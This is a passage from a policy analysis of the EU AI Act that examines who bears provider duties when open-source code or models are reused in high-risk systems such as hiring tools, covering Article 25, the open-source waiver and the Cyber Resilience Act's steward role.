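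On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published guidance on such questions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The draft explains how the Commission interprets the main concepts and gives practical examples. Like the Article 50 guidelines, it is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than first planned, and the Commission intended to adopt the final text by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

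Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups objected that the draft left legal uncertainties and could classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. The objection also matters to open-source developers who have no business, because any system the guidelines add to the high-risk category can no longer rely on Article 2(12) if someone places it on the market or puts it into service. A general-purpose assistant with an open licence is a hard case because its developer may never have chosen a use for it, but users can easily ask it to assess job applications.

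By the time of this consultation, the Eclipse-hosted working group had a separate group for AI policy and compliance. Dave Russo of the software company Red Hat proposed and leads this group, which first met on 29 June 2026. O'Riordan's *Agenda for Monday's kick-off* lists the high-risk consultation among the group's first topics, along with technical standards and the Act's research exemption. In *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act high-risk AI guidelines*, he had also planned a response from the whole working group, with first contributions due by 9 July.

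At the group's 27 July meeting, members heard that the Eclipse Foundation had submitted comments on the high-risk consultation (Valiño, *Approved Minutes from the AI policy and compliance SIG meeting*). The minutes also record informal feedback on cybersecurity standards for the AI Act. The group found that many people did not know how the Cyber Resilience Act applies to AI projects and models, and it considered writing an FAQ.

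## Who carries the provider's duties when community work is reused

Someone has to carry the provider's duties for a high-risk system, even if most of its code comes from people who never intended to build such a system. In 2023, while the Act was still a draft, the FSFE proposed a general principle for deciding who that should be.

### FSFE's principle

On 11 May 2023 the two lead committees of the European Parliament voted to protect free software in the Act. In FSFE's *EU Parliament wants to protect Free Software in AI regulation*, published the same day, senior policy consultant Alexander Sander argued that responsibility should fall on "the companies that profit from it on the market" rather than on developers. He added that smaller organisations and non-profit activities, including those of foundations, must be excluded. The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes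 to 28, and FSFE again argued that responsibility should fall on those who "significantly benefit" from free software on the market rather than on developers. Both times it also wanted this principle in the Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive, the EU's law on compensation for defective products.

Profit is the only explicit reason Sander gives for making companies responsible, but his argument seems to depend on two more. He also expects the shift of responsibility to protect consumers, which works only if the companies control how people use the software. And excluding small organisations makes most sense if they cannot afford to comply. In the standard case of a company that sells a hiring tool built on volunteers' code, all three reasons support making the company responsible.

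In other cases they differ. Profit is a fair reason to make someone pay for harm, but it is weak evidence of who could have prevented the harm. The employer also profits from the hiring tool, because it spends less on recruiters, while the university earns nothing from its exam-marking system but is still a provider.

The better reason for placing the provider's duties on the company is that it controlled how the tool was made. It chose the purpose, trained the tool on past applications and wrote the instructions, and the volunteers saw none of this. But if the company started from a model that someone else had trained, a bias in the tool may come from data that only the model's developer has seen.

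A small provider's limited budget is a good reason to help it but a poor reason to exempt it from its duties. A two-person start-up can sell a hiring tool, and the open-source project it relies on may have dozens of engineers on corporate salaries. If the tool rejects an applicant because of her age, she loses the job whatever the provider's size. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) helps small providers without exempting them from quality management, which may be proportionate to the provider's size as long as the level of protection stays the same.

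FSFE described Parliament's text as an exemption for non-profits and for free software projects up to the size of a micro-enterprise. The final Article 2(12) does not depend on non-profit status or size. A multinational can rely on it for a spam filter that it gives away, but a charity that places a hiring tool on the market cannot. Even the March 2023 draft, which Open Future reproduces, exempted components based on their licence, regardless of who made them. It mentioned micro-enterprises only to say that sales between them were not a sign of commercial activity. FSFE was probably describing who it expected to benefit rather than the legal test.

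In FSFE's July 2025 podcast episode, *SFP#36*, the host read out the final exemption and asked Sander to comment. Sander said FSFE had worked on the exemption to protect individual developers and their communities, so that small projects would not carry obligations in place of Big Tech. His answer did not address the exceptions.

### Two statements that seem to conflict

The members of Parliament who wrote to the Commission in April 2025 also recall, in a letter hosted by the Open Source Initiative, that compliance was to "fall upon the deployers or developers using the Open Source AI system". In his Linux Foundation Europe guide, Osborne tells developers that the exemption does not apply to them if they release a high-risk system.

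These statements are mostly about different cases. The members had in mind a company that builds on someone else's system, while Osborne was thinking of a developer whose own release is high-risk. The statements conflict only if volunteers publish a finished hiring tool and an employer uses it unchanged. In that case Osborne is closer to the law, because the members leave out the open-source exemption's exception for high-risk systems. But he assumes too quickly that every release triggers this exception. Under Article 2(12), it applies only if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service.

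### How Article 25 reassigns the duties

Article 25 covers what happens when a system passes from one party to another. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these situations:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The parties may allocate the duties differently by contract.
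- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 25(1) transfers the provider's duties only when someone has already placed the AI system on the market or put it into service. A company that builds a hiring tool from a software library is the provider regardless of Article 25(1), because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. Under Article 25(3), the maker of a product such as a medical device is the provider of a high-risk AI safety component if the component is placed on the market together with the product and under the product maker's name.

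Once a new provider takes over, the first one is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system", but it must still cooperate. The July 2026 amendment specified that this includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The amendment also made a breach of this duty punishable by a fine.

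The first provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that others are not to change its system into a high-risk one. Open-source developers can do this with a sentence in the documentation. They should not put it in the licence, because a ban on certain uses there could end their open-source status. The sentence may be unnecessary if Article 2(12) already exempts the system, but it is easy to add and useful if the exemption does not apply. It does not help a developer whose system was high-risk from the start.

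### The waiver for components and its gap

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers of public open-source components from the obligation to have a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, but it does not exempt suppliers of general-purpose AI models. The waiver goes back to Article 28(2) of the March 2023 draft, which freed developers of open-source components from such obligations to a provider who had integrated the component into a high-risk system. Article 28(2) made no exception for general-purpose models, though Article 2 of the draft excluded them from the general open-source exemption. The final law puts the exception in the waiver, and Recital 89 repeats it, so it is unlikely to be a drafting error.

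The 2026 amendment raised the question of whether the waiver still covers an open model with a single narrow task, such as extracting dates from a CV. The original wording, preserved in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, *Article 25*, did not mention AI models among the things a third party might supply. The current text lists "AI model" separately from "components", but the waiver still refers only to tools, services, processes and components. The better reading is that the waiver still covers such a model, because there would be no reason to exclude general-purpose models from it if models were not components.

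The gap exists for general-purpose models because Article 53(2) frees the provider of an open model from preparing documentation for every company that might integrate it, but does not mention Article 25. Read together, the two articles mean that the provider owes no such documentation to the maker of a spam filter but needs a written agreement with the maker of a hiring tool. Publishing weights for anyone to download can apparently count as "supplying" them to a particular company, though a provider might dispute this. Article 25's waiver covers people who make components accessible to the public, and they would not need it if public release never counted as supply.

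Such an agreement is hard to arrange with thousands of strangers. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act, may publish voluntary model contract terms, which could make standard agreements easier. Until it does, a cautious company may prefer a closed AI model that comes with a contract, which would work against the law's aim of encouraging open source.

### One hiring tool, five cases

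The table applies the text and the three statements to variations on the hiring example. FSFE, the members of Parliament and Osborne did not discuss these cases, so their columns are inferences. The one exception is that Sander explicitly wanted foundations' non-profit activities excluded.

| Case | Provider under the text | FSFE's principle | April 2025 letter | Osborne's guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
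| A company builds a volunteer library into its tool | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| An agency repurposes a general open-source system to rank applicants | The agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, if the original release was not high-risk |
| Volunteers publish a complete hiring tool, and an employer uses it | The volunteers, if they placed it on the market or supplied it directly to the employer; otherwise unclear | The employer, if saving money counts as profiting on the market | The employer | The volunteers |
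| A company builds its tool on an open general-purpose model | The company for the tool, the developer for the model | The company, and perhaps a model developer that also profits | The company | The company for the tool, the developer for the model |
| A foundation distributes the tool under its own name | The foundation, if it places the tool on the market or puts it into service | Not the foundation | Whoever uses or builds on the tool | The foundation |

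The library is the easy case. The company is the provider, and Article 25(4) frees the volunteers from having to sign anything.

An agency that changes the intended purpose of a system released by volunteers becomes its provider under Article 25, even if it changes no code. Article 25 does not strictly apply if the volunteers' release was never on the market, but an agency that develops the system further and sells it under its own name is a provider anyway.

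The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification could change this result. BSA (2026), a trade association of software companies, objects that the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its maker has prevented every potential high-risk use. If BSA reads the draft correctly, such a system could be high-risk from its first release. The agency would then not be turning a low-risk system into a high-risk one, and the original developers could be the providers from the start if they had placed the system on the market. Developers of open code can hardly prevent high-risk uses, although they can advise against them.

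The complete hiring tool could end up with a deployer and no provider, which is a gap in the Act's text. Like the student with her ranking program, volunteers who have no commercial activity and never dealt with the employer probably neither placed the tool on the market nor put it into service. The employer arguably puts it into service by starting to use it, which would end the exemption, but the employer did not develop it and so does not clearly meet the definition of a provider. A court would probably try to avoid leaving the tool without a provider, perhaps by treating an employer that adapts the tool and runs it under its own name as having developed it.

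FSFE's principle does not lead to a single answer for the general-purpose model, because the developer may be a large company that profits from its free model. The Act divides the duties. The hiring company is responsible for the tool, and the model's developer must still have a copyright policy, a training summary and the written agreement required by Article 25(4).

FSFE's principle and the law differ most for foundations. A foundation that has a tool developed and places it on the market under its own name is a provider, even if it is a charity. If someone else had already placed the tool on the market, the foundation would become the provider by rebranding it, unless a contract left the duties with the other party. To avoid these duties, a foundation could ask a member company to publish the high-risk version under the company's name, or argue that its own distribution is not commercial.

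### The steward role in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act has an intermediate role for open-source foundations. An *open-source software steward* is an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. It must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but it does not have to assess the product's conformity and does not face administrative fines. A contributor to an Eclipse Foundation mailing list, who was not speaking for the foundation, wrote that the role exists because foundations and community projects are not equivalent to companies that pay the Linux Foundation $500,000 a year for membership.

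Three of the five organisations, Linux Foundation Europe, the Open Source Initiative and the Eclipse Foundation, had opposed the first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to ITPro's *What's the EU's problem with open source?*, they were among 13 open-source bodies that wrote to legislators about it in April 2023. The Eclipse Foundation now praises the Act's steward concept, writing that "code without sustained, neutral, professional stewardship is code at risk". In *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* (June 2026), the Open Source Initiative welcomed measures to support foundations under the Act.

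None of the five appears to have asked publicly for a steward role in the AI Act. The closest sign of interest is O'Riordan's agenda for the Eclipse-hosted AI group, which lists the interaction between the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as a topic for coordination. The 2026 amendment already links the two laws on one point, since a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements now counts as meeting the AI Act's.

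A steward role would give the foundation in the last case some duties, but fewer than a provider has. It would probably do less for the public than it does in cybersecurity, because a foundation can publish a patch for a security hole in its code but can't fix a bias that comes from one company's old job applications.

### Whether integrators have enough information

Putting the duties on the company that reuses the code assumes that the company can learn enough to comply. The members of Parliament doubted this in their letter, especially for small companies that build on systems with undisclosed training data. *Open Source and AI*, by the French open-source consultancy inno3, adds that the Act's notion of open source does not guarantee a practical way to replicate a model. The waiver in Article 25(4) makes the problem worse because it leaves the company with no right to demand the missing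 information.

Supporters of the waiver can point to the documentation that open-source developers already publish. Recital 89 encourages these developers to provide model cards and data sheets, short documents that typically describe a model's intended uses and limits or a dataset's origin and contents. According to Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* (2024), many of the practices that the Act requires are already common in open source. Osborne agrees and lists free tools that companies can use to evaluate models themselves.

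This answers part of the objection. The hiring company can read the library's source code and test the finished tool without the volunteers' help. But a model card is voluntary and may leave out where the training data came from. Hugging Face's guide covers limited-risk systems and general-purpose models without systemic risk, so it does not show that the usual documentation is enough for a high-risk product.

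The company could still pay the volunteers to write what it needs, since the waiver only removes a duty. However, Recital 103 counts paid technical support as monetisation, so on a strict reading the volunteers could lose the waiver by accepting the money.

### The missing guidelines

Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25. The Commission sought views on the subject through a questionnaire in June and July 2025. AIOTI, an industry alliance, reproduced the questionnaire in its response, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025). That September, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission splits AI Act's guidelines on high-risk systems* (2025) that the AI Office would treat the obligations along the value chain separately from the classification of high-risk systems.

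The Commission then promised guidelines on the value chain for 2026, along with others on what counts as a substantial modification, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of the Commission's plans. The draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only classification. As of November 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published a draft on Article 25. The July amendment set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but no deadline for those on Article 25.
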